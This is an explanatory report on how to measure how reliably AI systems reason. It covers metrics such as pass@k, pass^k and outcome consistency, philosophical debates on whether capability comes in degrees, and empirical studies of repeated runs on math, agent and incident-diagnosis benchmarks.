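# Measuring how reliably AI systems reason, and whether that reliability comes in degrees

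## What reliable reasoning is, and three ways it could come in degrees

Reasoning reliability is how dependably an AI system reasons correctly across repeated attempts at a problem, equivalent wordings of it and related problems. Developers usually report a system's average score on a fixed set of test questions, which doesn't show whether the system would get the same question right a second time, or with the names changed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of average scores for AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Agents are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing the web or changing a booking. Two agents can have the same success rate even if one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails at random.

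One problem is how to measure that difference. Another is whether reliability comes in degrees that depend on a system's training, or whether a system either has a general method for a kind of problem or lacks it. Philosophers argued over a version of this question decades before today's systems existed, and the current dispute uses many of their terms.

### The systems and the vocabulary

The systems at issue are mostly large language models. A language model is an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The choice of token usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. When Rabanser and colleagues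 switched that chance off, on the models that permit it, repeated runs still differed. They attributed the remaining variation to factors such as rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and the load on the server.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a corpus that can run to trillions of words. The pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not dependably follow instructions. Posttraining then makes it usable, with curated examples of prompts and responses and with human rankings of answers, as Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards correct answers to problems where a program can check them, as in mathematics and code. These models write intermediate reasoning text, called a chain of thought,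 before they answer. The extra text lets them solve multi-step problems that they could not solve in a single pass through the network, though researchers dispute how far it shows what produced the answer.

Reasoning has no agreed definition. The philosopher Paul Boghossian proposed a demanding account, on which a thinker reasons only if she takes her premises to justify her conclusion. That seems to require beliefs, which language models may not have. Looser accounts require only the right kind of transition between internal states, and the loosest allow that animals without language can reason. For measuring reliability, it is enough to define reasoning as getting from given information to a conclusion by steps that support it.

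The basic quantity is the success probability, the chance that a given system solves a given problem on one attempt under stated conditions. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability*, treat a language model as its weights and architecture alone. They count everything else (how text is split into tokens, the sampling procedure, the wording of the prompt) as background conditions, and changing any of these can change the result.

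Accuracy is a system's average probability of success over a set of problems. Consistency is how similar a system's results are when it repeats the same task, whether right or wrong, so a system that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent on it. Robustness is how well performance holds up when someone changes a problem in a way that should not matter, such as writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right.

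### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose that system A always solves half of the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while system B solves each problem half the time. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but two other measures distinguish them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, a problem with success probability p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k and a pass^k of p^k. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

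B has p = 0.5 on every item, so its pass^5 is 1 in 32 and its pass@5 is 31 in 32. Repeated attempts don't change A's score.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| pass^5 | 50% | about 3% |
| pass@5 | 50% | about 97% |

A and B are the two extremes. At a given accuracy *a*, pass^k must lie between *a*^k, its value for B, and *a*, its value for A. Similarly, pass@k must lie between *a* for A and 1 − (1 − *a*)^k for B. A system in between might nearly always solve some problems, almost never solve others, and solve the rest only some of the time. A single run of the test cannot show how large that last group is, because A and B have the same expected score on a single run. Measuring it takes repeated runs, and estimating these quantities from only a few runs is itself difficult.

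Whether A or B is the more reliable reasoner depends partly on the use. A is the better choice for someone who can tell which half of the problems it can solve, for instance because A states higher confidence on those than on the rest. Good calibration alone would not be enough, since A would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 50% confidence on every problem. B suits someone with an easy way to check answers, such as a program that verifies proofs, who can run B five times and keep whatever passes. Without a checker, B is close to useless, and on a test of yes-or-no questions, flipping a coin would match its figures exactly.

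Harding and Sharadin extend the point with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, so it has some chance of producing any given answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a one-token answer, UNIFORM's pass@k reaches 50% at about 35,000 attempts, but nobody would want to say that it can do the problem.

### What "graded" can mean

A claim that reasoning reliability comes in degrees can be about a single problem, how problems compare, or how systems compare. These three claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

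For a single problem, the claim that reliability comes in degrees means that the probability of success is strictly between 0 and 1, as B's is on every problem it attempts. Repeated runs would count against this if they always agreed, making every success probability 0 or 1, as A's are. The claim is weak, though, because almost any system that samples its output, including UNIFORM, has some chance of success and some chance of failure on almost any problem. The more interesting question is how many problems have success probabilities well away from both 0 and 1.

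One can also accept the probabilities and still treat capability as something a model either has or lacks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), a paper on RLVR, sorts tasks by the model's probability of success. Tasks below a vanishingly small bound count as impossible for the model, tasks above a threshold δ count as reliably solvable, and tasks in between fall in a volatile region. The threshold keeps lucky guesses from counting as capability, but the analyst chooses it, so a task with a success probability of 0.85 is within the model's capability only if δ is set below 0.85.

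Reliability could come in degrees across problems, meaning that the probability of success falls gradually as problems get harder, longer or less like the training material. Near-certain success up to some point and near-certain failure just beyond it would count against this claim. So would solving hard problems and failing easy ones in no discernible order. A smooth accuracy curve does not by itself establish the claim, because averaging over kinds of problem with different sharp limits can also produce one. Suppose a system always solves one kind of problem up to one step long and always fails longer ones, with a limit of two steps for a second kind, and so on up to ten steps for a tenth. Its average accuracy across the ten kinds falls in a straight line from 100% on one-step problems to 10% on ten-step problems, even though its probability of success on each problem is exactly 0 or 1.

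The claim about how systems compare is that one scale ranks them all. A and B are already a problem for it, since A ranks first on pass^5 and B ranks first on pass@5. In practice, reversals would count against the claim if they were too large and too stable to be noise, with one system leading on some measures or some kinds of problem and trailing on others.

Rabanser and colleagues report something close to this. In their tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, calibration and robustness generally improved with model size, while smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task. Their tasks mix reasoning with handling tools and web pages, so the result is only suggestive for reasoning alone. They also compute an overall reliability score, an equal-weight average of consistency,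 robustness and predictability (which covers calibration), but they describe such choices as subjective. Averaging always produces a single ranking, so the claim requires the ranking to stay the same when the weights change.

People often add that a system's training history determines how reliably it reasons. This is almost trivially true in the sense that training sets the weights. The stronger claim is that someone who knew what a model had trained on, and how, could predict its success probabilities. It would count against this claim if two models shared data and procedure, differed only in their random starting weights, and ended up with lastingly different success probabilities on the same kinds of problem. It would also count against it if a model's success probabilities jumped without further training, and Harding and Sharadin collect cases that look like this. Adding worked examples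 to the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and changing the sampling procedure have each raised scores without changing the weights. On one set of abstract puzzles, changing how the input was split into tokens also raised scores.

A defender can reply that training determines what a model can do under good conditions, and that actual conditions determine how much of that capability it displays. This may well be right, but it depends on a distinction between having a capability and displaying it.

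Whether reliability comes in degrees is a separate question from whether it depends on training. A model's success could fall smoothly with length because of its architecture, regardless of its training data, and training could also teach a model an all-or-nothing rule.

### Having the rule or lacking it

Opponents of the graded view can accept that scores vary while denying that the reasoning behind them comes in degrees. Take modus ponens, the rule for concluding Q from P and "if P then Q". It works the same way whatever P and Q are about. A procedure that draws the right conclusion about cats but the wrong one about zirconium is a different procedure that happens to agree with modus ponens about cats, rather than a weaker form of modus ponens. On this view, a score measures how closely a system's answers match the rule's, which can vary by degree even though the system either uses the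 rule or does not.

Millière and Buckner describe the contrast in terms from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Some computations are content-specific, such as a learned disposition to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Others follow the same procedure whatever the content, and philosophers tend to associate these with the generality of reasoning.

The older form of the argument is about systematicity, the lawful way abilities cluster. For example, anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". The classic explanation is that people build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together, so the same process works for both sentences. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this to pose a dilemma for neural networks, which have no built-in symbols or rules for combining them. Either networks fail to capture systematicity,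 or they succeed only by implementing a classical symbol system. The argument has force against the view that a learner picks up each case separately, because on that view the clustering is an accident.

Experiments on the question control the training data so that memory cannot explain success. Standard transformers, the type of network behind current language models, were near-perfect at putting known words into familiar structures but failed almost completely on structures absent from their training. For example, the training sentences attached prepositional phrases only to objects, while some test sentences attached them to subjects. Later work by Wu, Qiu and colleagues, which Millière and Buckner also describe, traced at least part of the failure to quirks in how the benchmark wrote out its answers, rather than to a missing rule. The same kind of network did markedly better without those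 quirks. Near-zero scores and high scores are therefore both weak evidence of whether a network has learned a rule.

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni addressed the 1988 dilemma by training a transformer on many small, randomly generated language tasks. It matched human accuracy on new instructions and reproduced characteristic human errors. Critics replied that it failed on trivial variations and could not handle more repetitions of an element than its training had contained. They concluded that it had learned a sophisticated kind of pattern matching. Millière and Buckner think the disagreement depends on whether the model is compared with an idealised symbol system, which is guaranteed to be systematic, or with people, who are not.

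### Slips and flukes

The standard way to reconcile a general rule with patchy results goes back to Noam Chomsky, who separated competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone actually does on an occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) shows that performance can differ from competence in either direction. A good golfer who misses an easy putt still had the ability to make it, while a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime doesn't have the ability to do so.

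The appeal to slips helps the all-or-nothing view considerably, because it explains success probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. A system may have the rule but slip on one attempt in ten. If the slips fall evenly and independently, its success probability is 0.9 on every problem, its pass^5 is 59% and its pass@5 is 99.999%. A system that has memorised the answers to nine-tenths of the problems and always fails the rest also has an accuracy of 90%, but its pass^5 and pass@5 are both 90%. So the appeal to slips makes predictions, at least in a simple case like this one.

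The claim that a system has a rule but slips in applying it can also be used to excuse any failure. It is credible only if the failures occur on familiar and unfamiliar content alike and stop when their cause is removed. Even this test is imperfect, because a system may have the rule and still slip more on some content than on other content. Millière and Buckner cite work by G. Kim and colleagues on syllogisms, arguments of the form "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". The work suggests that language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms that doesn't depend on their content, but that factual knowledge elsewhere in the model can override it when logic and belief conflict. If so, the model has the rule, but its slips still depend on what the argument is about. People similarly accept an invalid syllogism more readily when they believe its conclusion.

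Harding and Sharadin try to build all this into a definition. Their running example is Kevin, who judges whether vases are Ming or forgeries. Kevin can fail in bad light and still have the ability. He can also get every vase right without having it, if he has seen them all before and remembers the labels. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying", without claiming that models have intentions.

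They suggest testing a model by changing the input. If it answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "+" becomes "plus". A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question gets the original sum right but fails the test, because its answer stays at 57 when the sum changes. Outputs that fail are excluded before anyone assesses how reliable the model is.

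In this account, the word "reliably" allows for degrees. Harding and Sharadin let the threshold vary with the capability, since for something like hate speech a single success may be cause for concern. The encyclopedia attributes a similar view of human ability to Romy Jaster: a person has an ability if she succeeds in a "sufficiently high proportion" of the relevant situations in which she intends to. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes a similar approach in engineering. It defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items, and it does not treat one failed item as a diagnosis, because ambiguous wording or an error in reading off the answer can cause the failure. All three base a yes-or-no judgment on a quantity that varies continuously.

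Harding and Sharadin's definition is awkward for studying reliability because it requires only that a model succeed dependably under *some* set of conditions. A model that adds dependably under one peculiar prompt and badly under every other therefore has the general capability to add. They address this with a separate notion of ability in a particular deployment, based on the conditions the model will actually encounter. The encyclopedia describes a comparable spectrum for people, from abilities they can exercise in a wide range of circumstances to those that need a windless day and a well-kept tennis court. Reasoning reliability depends more on how wide the range of suitable conditions is than on whether any exist.

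### Degrees all the way down

The best case for the graded view starts from how models generalise. In an earlier survey, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner begin with Blockhead, a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It converses as well as an adult by looking up each reply in a huge store its makers prepared in advance. Millière and Buckner take it as their null hypothesis that language models are Blockheads, and argue that the evidence goes against it. Models can repeat long passages of their training text, but they also blend patterns from it into new outputs.

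Many ways of solving a problem fall between looking up the answer and following a rule. A model can apply a more or less abstract pattern to a problem that is more or less similar to those in its training. If its success depends on how well its training covers similar problems, then its reliability should come in degrees, because that coverage varies by degree.

Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on transcripts of Othello games, shows how reliability might increase by degrees inside a model. Researchers found a map of the board in its internal states, and when they altered the map, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered position. Later analysis suggested that the map came from many local rules of thumb, some of them conflicting, rather than a single consistent algorithm. Together these rules gave statistically reliable predictions. In such a system, each additional rule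 of thumb could raise reliability a little, and there need not be a point at which the model acquires a single general rule. People's judgments of arguments are biased by whether the conclusion is believable, so if reasoning required a rule that content never affects, they would not qualify as reasoners.

Defenders of the rule also have a counterexample. Y. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer to work out the values of variables in short symbolic programs, where one variable may take its value from another. The network first used shallow heuristics tied to particular content, then developed a general mechanism that tracked assignments whatever the variables and values were. If that is typical, a score may rise slowly because a rule is replacing heuristics, and only that transition is gradual. However, the programs were synthetic, and Millière and Buckner are cautious about extending the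 result to models trained on ordinary text.

A system's answers alone may not show which capability it has. Harding and Sharadin concede that their test cannot distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour under all conditions, and for such cases they point to research on models' internal workings. They also accept that if Kevin had a heuristic that gave the right verdict on every vase, it would be fair to say that he can use it to detect forgeries. By that standard, a system whose heuristics together covered every case would have the ability, and the open question about any given system is where its heuristics fail.

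## Running the same task many times

The most direct way to measure a system's probability of success on a task is to run the task many times. If the system succeeds in c of n attempts, the observed success rate, c/n, estimates its success probability p. On average, (c/n)^k overestimates pass^k, the chance that k attempts all succeed, because it rises more when luck pushes c/n up than it falls when luck pushes c/n down by the same amount.

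The usual estimators avoid this by counting groups of runs. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k runs out of n. Pass@k is the fraction of those groups with at least one success, and pass^k is the fraction with nothing but successes:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a system succeeds on six of eight runs and k = 4, there are 70 possible groups of four runs. Fifteen of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%, whereas raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 32%. No group contains only failures, because the system failed just twice, so pass@4 is 100%.

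These figures are rough for a single task. One more success would have raised pass^4 from 21% to 50%, and one fewer would have cut it to 7%. Averaging over many tasks removes most of this noise, provided the runs are independent.

An average success rate over repeated runs doesn't show whether an agent's reliability on each task comes in degrees. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called LOGIGEN-32B (SFT) on 20,000 automatically generated tasks. They ran it four times on the retail part of τ²-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers under a shop's rules, and its average success rate was 82.0%. An agent with this average and the same chance of success on every task would succeed in all four runs on 45% of the tasks, while one that always completed some tasks and always failed the others would do so on 82%. Distinguishing these cases requires the number of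 successful runs for each task.

### Requiring most attempts to succeed

Pass^k is a harsh measure when k is large. A system that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all of 16 attempts right only 44% of the time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed a more flexible measure called G-Pass@k, in which the tester chooses how many of the k attempts have to succeed. The tester sets a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and the measure is the chance that at least τk of the k attempts (rounded up) are right:

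G-Pass@k(τ) = Σ C(c, j) · C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), summed over j from ⌈τk⌉ to c

Each term counts the groups of k runs that contain exactly j successes. In the example above, with τ = 0.75, at least three of the four attempts must succeed. Of the 70 groups, 40 contain three successes and 15 contain four, so the score is 55/70, or 79%. With τ = 1 the measure equals pass^4, and as τ approaches 0 it becomes pass@4.

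Liu and colleagues ran each model 48 times on LiveMathBench, a bilingual set of problems from mathematics competitions and examinations. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but few other studies show in as much detail how success varies from problem to problem. They report scores at thresholds of 8, 12 and 16 correct attempts out of 16. The score at 8 minus the score at 12 gives the share of problems that a model would solve 8 to 11 times out of 16, and the score at 12 minus the score at 16 gives the share it would solve 12 to 15 times.

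| Correct attempts out of 16 | GPT-4o, LiveMathBench | o1-mini, LiveMathBench | DeepSeek R1, LiveMathBench | o1-mini, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 58.1% | 23.7% | 16.4% | 37.8% |
| 8–11 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 8.9% |
| 12–15 | 10.7% | 19.0% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| 16 | 22.2% | 48.3% | 69.5% | 15.6% |

OpenAI's o1-mini gives the cleanest test, because Liu and colleagues also report its average accuracy over 20 attempts, which was 74.1% on LiveMathBench. If o1-mini had the same chance of success on every problem, it would get all 16 attempts right on fewer than 1% of them. If it always solved some problems and always failed the rest, it would get all 16 right on 74.1%. The actual figure was 48.3%, well below the second prediction but far above the first. Most of the variation in whether o1-mini succeeds therefore comes from differences between problems.

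The last column of the table shows the same model's results on problems from AIME 2024, an American competition. Its average accuracy was 60.3%, but it got all 16 attempts right on only 15.6% of the problems. On another 38%, it got between 12 and 15 right. A problem that the model solves nine times out of ten would usually fall in that range, so the model often seems to have a working method but make mistakes in carrying it out. Whether success seems to come in degrees can therefore depend on the test as well as the model.

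The gap between pass@16 and pass^16 can be much wider than this. On the harder of two parts of LiveMathBench that Liu and colleagues examined, QwQ-32B-Preview solved 88.4% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts and 11.7% of them every time. They describe such drops as instability, which is fair but incomplete, because part of any such drop comes simply from requiring a model with a success probability below 1 to succeed 16 times in a row.

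### Why identical runs differ

A setting called temperature controls how often a model's sampling procedure picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so two runs on the same input should match word for word, but in practice they often differ.

Two of the causes mentioned earlier, rounding and server load, work together. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the last digits of the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different answers. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size and the scheduling of work on the chip can both change the order of additions inside the network. The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect.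 But when two tokens are almost equally probable, as happens many times in a long chain of thought, such a difference can change which one is more probable, and the model then continues a different text.

An agent's results can also vary for reasons outside the model. Web pages change between runs, and in tests like τ²-Bench a second language model plays the customer, so the agent may face a slightly different conversation each time.

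Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran several reasoning procedures at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 and compared the spread of scores between runs. The spread was about as wide at zero as at 0.7, and in several cases wider. They conclude that random choice of tokens does not fully explain the variation, and suggest batching, other features of the provider's servers, and randomness built into the procedures themselves as other possible causes.

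Temperature can still have a large effect on individual answers, even when it has almost none on the spread of total scores, which is what Potatmitis and colleagues measured. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, was consistent on 53% of general-knowledge questions at a temperature of 0.3, 25% at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. Over the same range, the standard deviation of its total score rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points.

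### Steady totals and unsteady answers

A system's total score can stay steady across runs even when its individual answers change, because chance successes and failures on different questions mostly cancel out. A system that answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions by flipping a fair coin for each would usually score within two percentage points of 50%, though it would have no settled answer to any of them. Similar total scores across runs are therefore poor evidence that a system is reliable on particular problems.

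Subject to that caution, ReasonBENCH is the most thorough study of repeated runs in this report. Potatmitis and colleagues ran each set-up 30 times on six tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, programming, science questions and sonnet writing. In one part, they used a single model (GPT-4.1 Nano) and compared ten reasoning strategies, which are procedures for using the model to reach an answer. Some strategies ask for a single answer, others take a vote among several answers, and others search through a tree of partial solutions. In the other part, they kept the prompting fixed and compared 12 models.

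The score distributions overlapped enough to make single runs misleading. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored the second-best in 77% of paired runs, so someone who tried each strategy once would have about a one-in-four chance of failing to pick the better one. The best model outscored the second-best in 88% of paired runs.

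They also split the variation in individual results into sources. About three quarters came from identifiable sources, mainly how hard the items were and which systems did well on which tasks and items. Repeat effects accounted for only 1.2% of the variation in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. A repeat effect here is a shift that raises or lowers a whole run together, so these small figures don't show that rerunning hardly matters. If a system fails on one item in the first run and on a different item in the second, that variation counts towards the unexplained remainder, which was 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models. The remainder probably contains other things too, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the answers to individual items vary between runs.

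Potatmitis and colleagues then tried to reduce the spread. Clearer prompts and better software for reading off the answers together raised average scores but left the spread unchanged. Asking models to reason for longer raised costs without reliably improving the average or the spread. On the arithmetic puzzles, replacing the model's judgments of its own partial solutions with those of a perfect judge raised the average and narrowed the spread. For strategies that search, then, much of the variation comes from the model misjudging which partial solutions are promising.

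Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average and varied least between runs, while DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B Thinking had the lowest averages and varied most. Another model graded the answers on one of the six tasks, so some of the measured variation may come from the grader.

Pinhanez and colleagues found a similar pattern with size. Their three medium-sized models, with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), were consistent on 96% to 99% of the general-knowledge questions at their best temperatures. Most of the small models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, were consistent on 50% to 80%. But consistent answers were not always correct. Llama-3.3-70B was consistently right on 80% of the questions, consistently wrong on 18%, and inconsistent on only 2%, which makes it close to the all-or-nothing system A of the previous section on this test.

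### The Princeton study

Rabanser, Kapoor and their colleagues at Princeton studied agents, which must carry out long sequences of actions rather than answer a multiple-choice question with a letter. The final version of their study, which they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because the others had errors such as faulty answer keys. Each agent attempted each task five times. In separate runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at a fixed rate of 20%. They also asked the agents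 to rate their own confidence after finishing. From these results they computed twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the mix of actions, in the order of actions, and in cost and time |
| Robustness | how much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | calibration; discrimination (whether successes get higher confidence than failures); and the Brier score, which combines both |
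| Safety | how often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

Rabanser and colleagues average three groups of measures into an overall reliability score. They leave out a fourth group, safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Agreement in outcome across runs makes up a third of the consistency score, and so only a ninth of the overall score. The rest includes whether an agent takes similar steps each time and how well its confidence predicts success.

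Their main finding is that reliability rose more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's narrower range of possible actions may make consistent behaviour easier. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. The agents' costs were unpredictable, especially on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but on GAIA they got better only at estimating how often they would succeed overall, not at telling which tasks they would fail.

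Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that accompanies the paper, scores all 15 agents. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges are hard to compare because an agent that fails five out of six tasks already has a reliability of 0.69, which leaves little room to improve. It may be fairer to compare how much each measure's shortfall from a perfect score shrinks between the lowest-ranked agent and the highest-ranked. The failure rate falls by 70%, from 83.3% to 25.4%, and the shortfall in reliability falls by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13. On this comparison, reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by much less than the raw scores suggest.

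The Princeton team of Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan raised a related doubt in *New Paper*, which announced the preprint. Reliability can rise more slowly than accuracy without rising slowly in absolute terms. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. The team doesn't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before.

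### What outcome consistency measures

The metric closest to pass^k is outcome consistency, which measures how much repeated runs of a task agree on success or failure. The final paper defines it as the mean over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is now the observed success rate in the five runs. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Two independent runs of a task with success probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and (2p − 1)² equals 1 minus twice that probability.

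The preprint used a different formula, which didn't work as intended. It divided the variance of the five results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the answer from 1. But when a result can only be a pass or a fail, the success rate determines the variance, so the ratio would be 1 for every task with a split result. The preprint also calculated the variance with a standard correction for small samples, which multiplied it by 5/4. Every task with a split result therefore scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. The code replaced negative scores with zero, so a task with four successes out of five scored the same as one with three. In effect, the metric was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, and the published range of 30% to 75% is best read that way.

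Four readers independently spotted the mistake. On the tracker, the team attributes it to the small-sample correction, but removing that correction alone would have given every split task a score of zero. The new formula works because it also divides by 0.25 for every task, the largest variance a pass-or-fail task can have. The final paper's range, 0.55 to 0.87, is not directly comparable with the old one because the team changed the formula, added newer models, and closed several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers.

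The corrected metric still has two peculiarities. The first is that, with five runs, it scores an inconsistent agent too high on average. An agent that succeeds on every task with probability one half should score 0. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of five results, 2 are unanimous, 10 split four to one and 20 split three to two, so the agent's average score is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2. In general, the expected score exceeds the true value by 4q(1 − q)/n, where q is the agent's true success probability and n is the number of runs. With 30 runs, the same agent would average about 0.03.

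The second peculiarity matters more because it bears on the main finding. Outcome consistency depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. The average of the squares of a set of numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average, so an agent with mean accuracy *a* must have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.64 at 90%, and 0.96 at 99%. It also rises as accuracy falls below 50%, because an agent that nearly always fails must be consistent.

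The tracker's scores fit this pattern. The least accurate agent, which succeeds on 16.7% of tasks, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while the lowest consistency, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50.3% accuracy. When an agent improves from very low to middling accuracy, its outcome consistency may well fall because it now solves some tasks some of the time. Rabanser and colleagues saw a similar effect in GAIA, where some agents were more consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they failed them every time. A flat trend in consistency could partly reflect this effect of accuracy rather than a lack of progress, and comparing systems at similar accuracy would help to separate the two.

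### Aptitude and unreliability

Philippe Laban and colleagues run each task many times. They take a system's results near the top of its range (the 90th percentile) as its aptitude and use results near the bottom (the 10th percentile) to measure its unreliability. They found that when a model receives a task in pieces over several turns of conversation, its performance falls mainly because it becomes less reliable.

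In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to finding the causes of software failures. When a large online service breaks down, the fault may lie in any of dozens or hundreds of components, and one failing component can make others look faulty. They collected 90 such incidents, gave models the records of each, and scored the models on whether their first answer named the true cause.

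In this part of the study, they ran two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, three times on each incident. Each run was either right or wrong, so they defined aptitude as the share of incidents that a model solved at least once, and unreliability as the share it solved in some runs but not all. In the terms used here, aptitude is pass@3, and unreliability is pass@3 minus pass^3.

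Each model ran in two kinds of agent, one that queried the records as a database and one that wrote its own analysis code. Moving from Luna to Sol raised aptitude by only 2 to 7 percentage points but cut unreliability from 32–36% to 7–8%. Sol solved few incidents that Luna never solved, and its main advantage was regularly solving those that Luna solved only occasionally.

Higher accuracy explains only part of the fall in unreliability. Luna's average accuracy with the code-writing agent was 68.9%. If it had the same chance of success on every incident, it would get mixed results on 64% of them, which is the maximum for that accuracy. Its actual figure was about half of that. Sol's average accuracy was 87.0%, so its maximum was 34%, and its actual figure was about a fifth of that. Even allowing for the difference in accuracy, Sol was closer than Luna to either always succeeding or always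 failing on a given incident.

"Aptitude" is a generous name for solving an incident at least once in three tries. A single random guess had a median chance of 3.45% of being right, so on a typical incident, random guessing would succeed at least once in three tries about 10% of the time. More runs would raise both Luna's aptitude and its unreliability by giving it more chances to get lucky. The experiment directly shows that Luna could already find most of the causes some of the time. Its aptitude was 84% to 86%, which left little room for improvement.

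### Why the two findings differ

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability lagged behind accuracy, whereas Bi and colleagues found that the stronger model gained mostly in reliability. Much of the conflict arises because the two studies define reliability differently. Rabanser and colleagues' overall score covers more than repeated success, including the order of an agent's actions, its costs and its confidence. Bi and colleagues measured only whether the answer was right each time.

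The two are easy to compare on that narrower question because their formulas measure the same thing. A task with success probability p gives mixed results over three runs with probability 3p(1 − p), and its outcome consistency is 1 − 4p(1 − p). On Princeton's five-run scale, including its upward bias, Luna would score about 0.62 to 0.66 and Sol about 0.92, which would put Luna among the less consistent agents on the tracker and Sol above all of them.

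The tracker also gives some support to Bi and colleagues. Its four most accurate agents, with accuracies between 74.6% and 80.0%, have the four highest scores for outcome consistency (whether repeated runs agree on success), from 0.81 to 0.87. The overall trend looks flatter because outcome consistency counts for only a ninth of the overall score, and because some of the weaker agents consistently failed.

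The starting accuracies also differ. Luna and Sol are both well above 50% accuracy, where higher accuracy tends to increase consistency. Many of the Princeton agents started below 50%, where higher accuracy tends to reduce it.

The type of task probably matters too. In the root-cause study, the evidence was fixed and the agent had to name one component from a list, so the right answer was the same whatever steps it took. In GAIA, agents search the web, and a different first search can lead to a different answer. Rabanser and colleagues saw the least improvement there. Working over many turns doesn't seem to be the problem in itself, though. In Bi and colleagues' study, Luna's aptitude was 10 or 11 points higher when it investigated over many steps than when it was given a single call, and its unreliability changed little. Laban and colleagues found nearly the reverse for conversations, perhaps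 because the agents chose their own steps, while the conversations gave the model its task in pieces.

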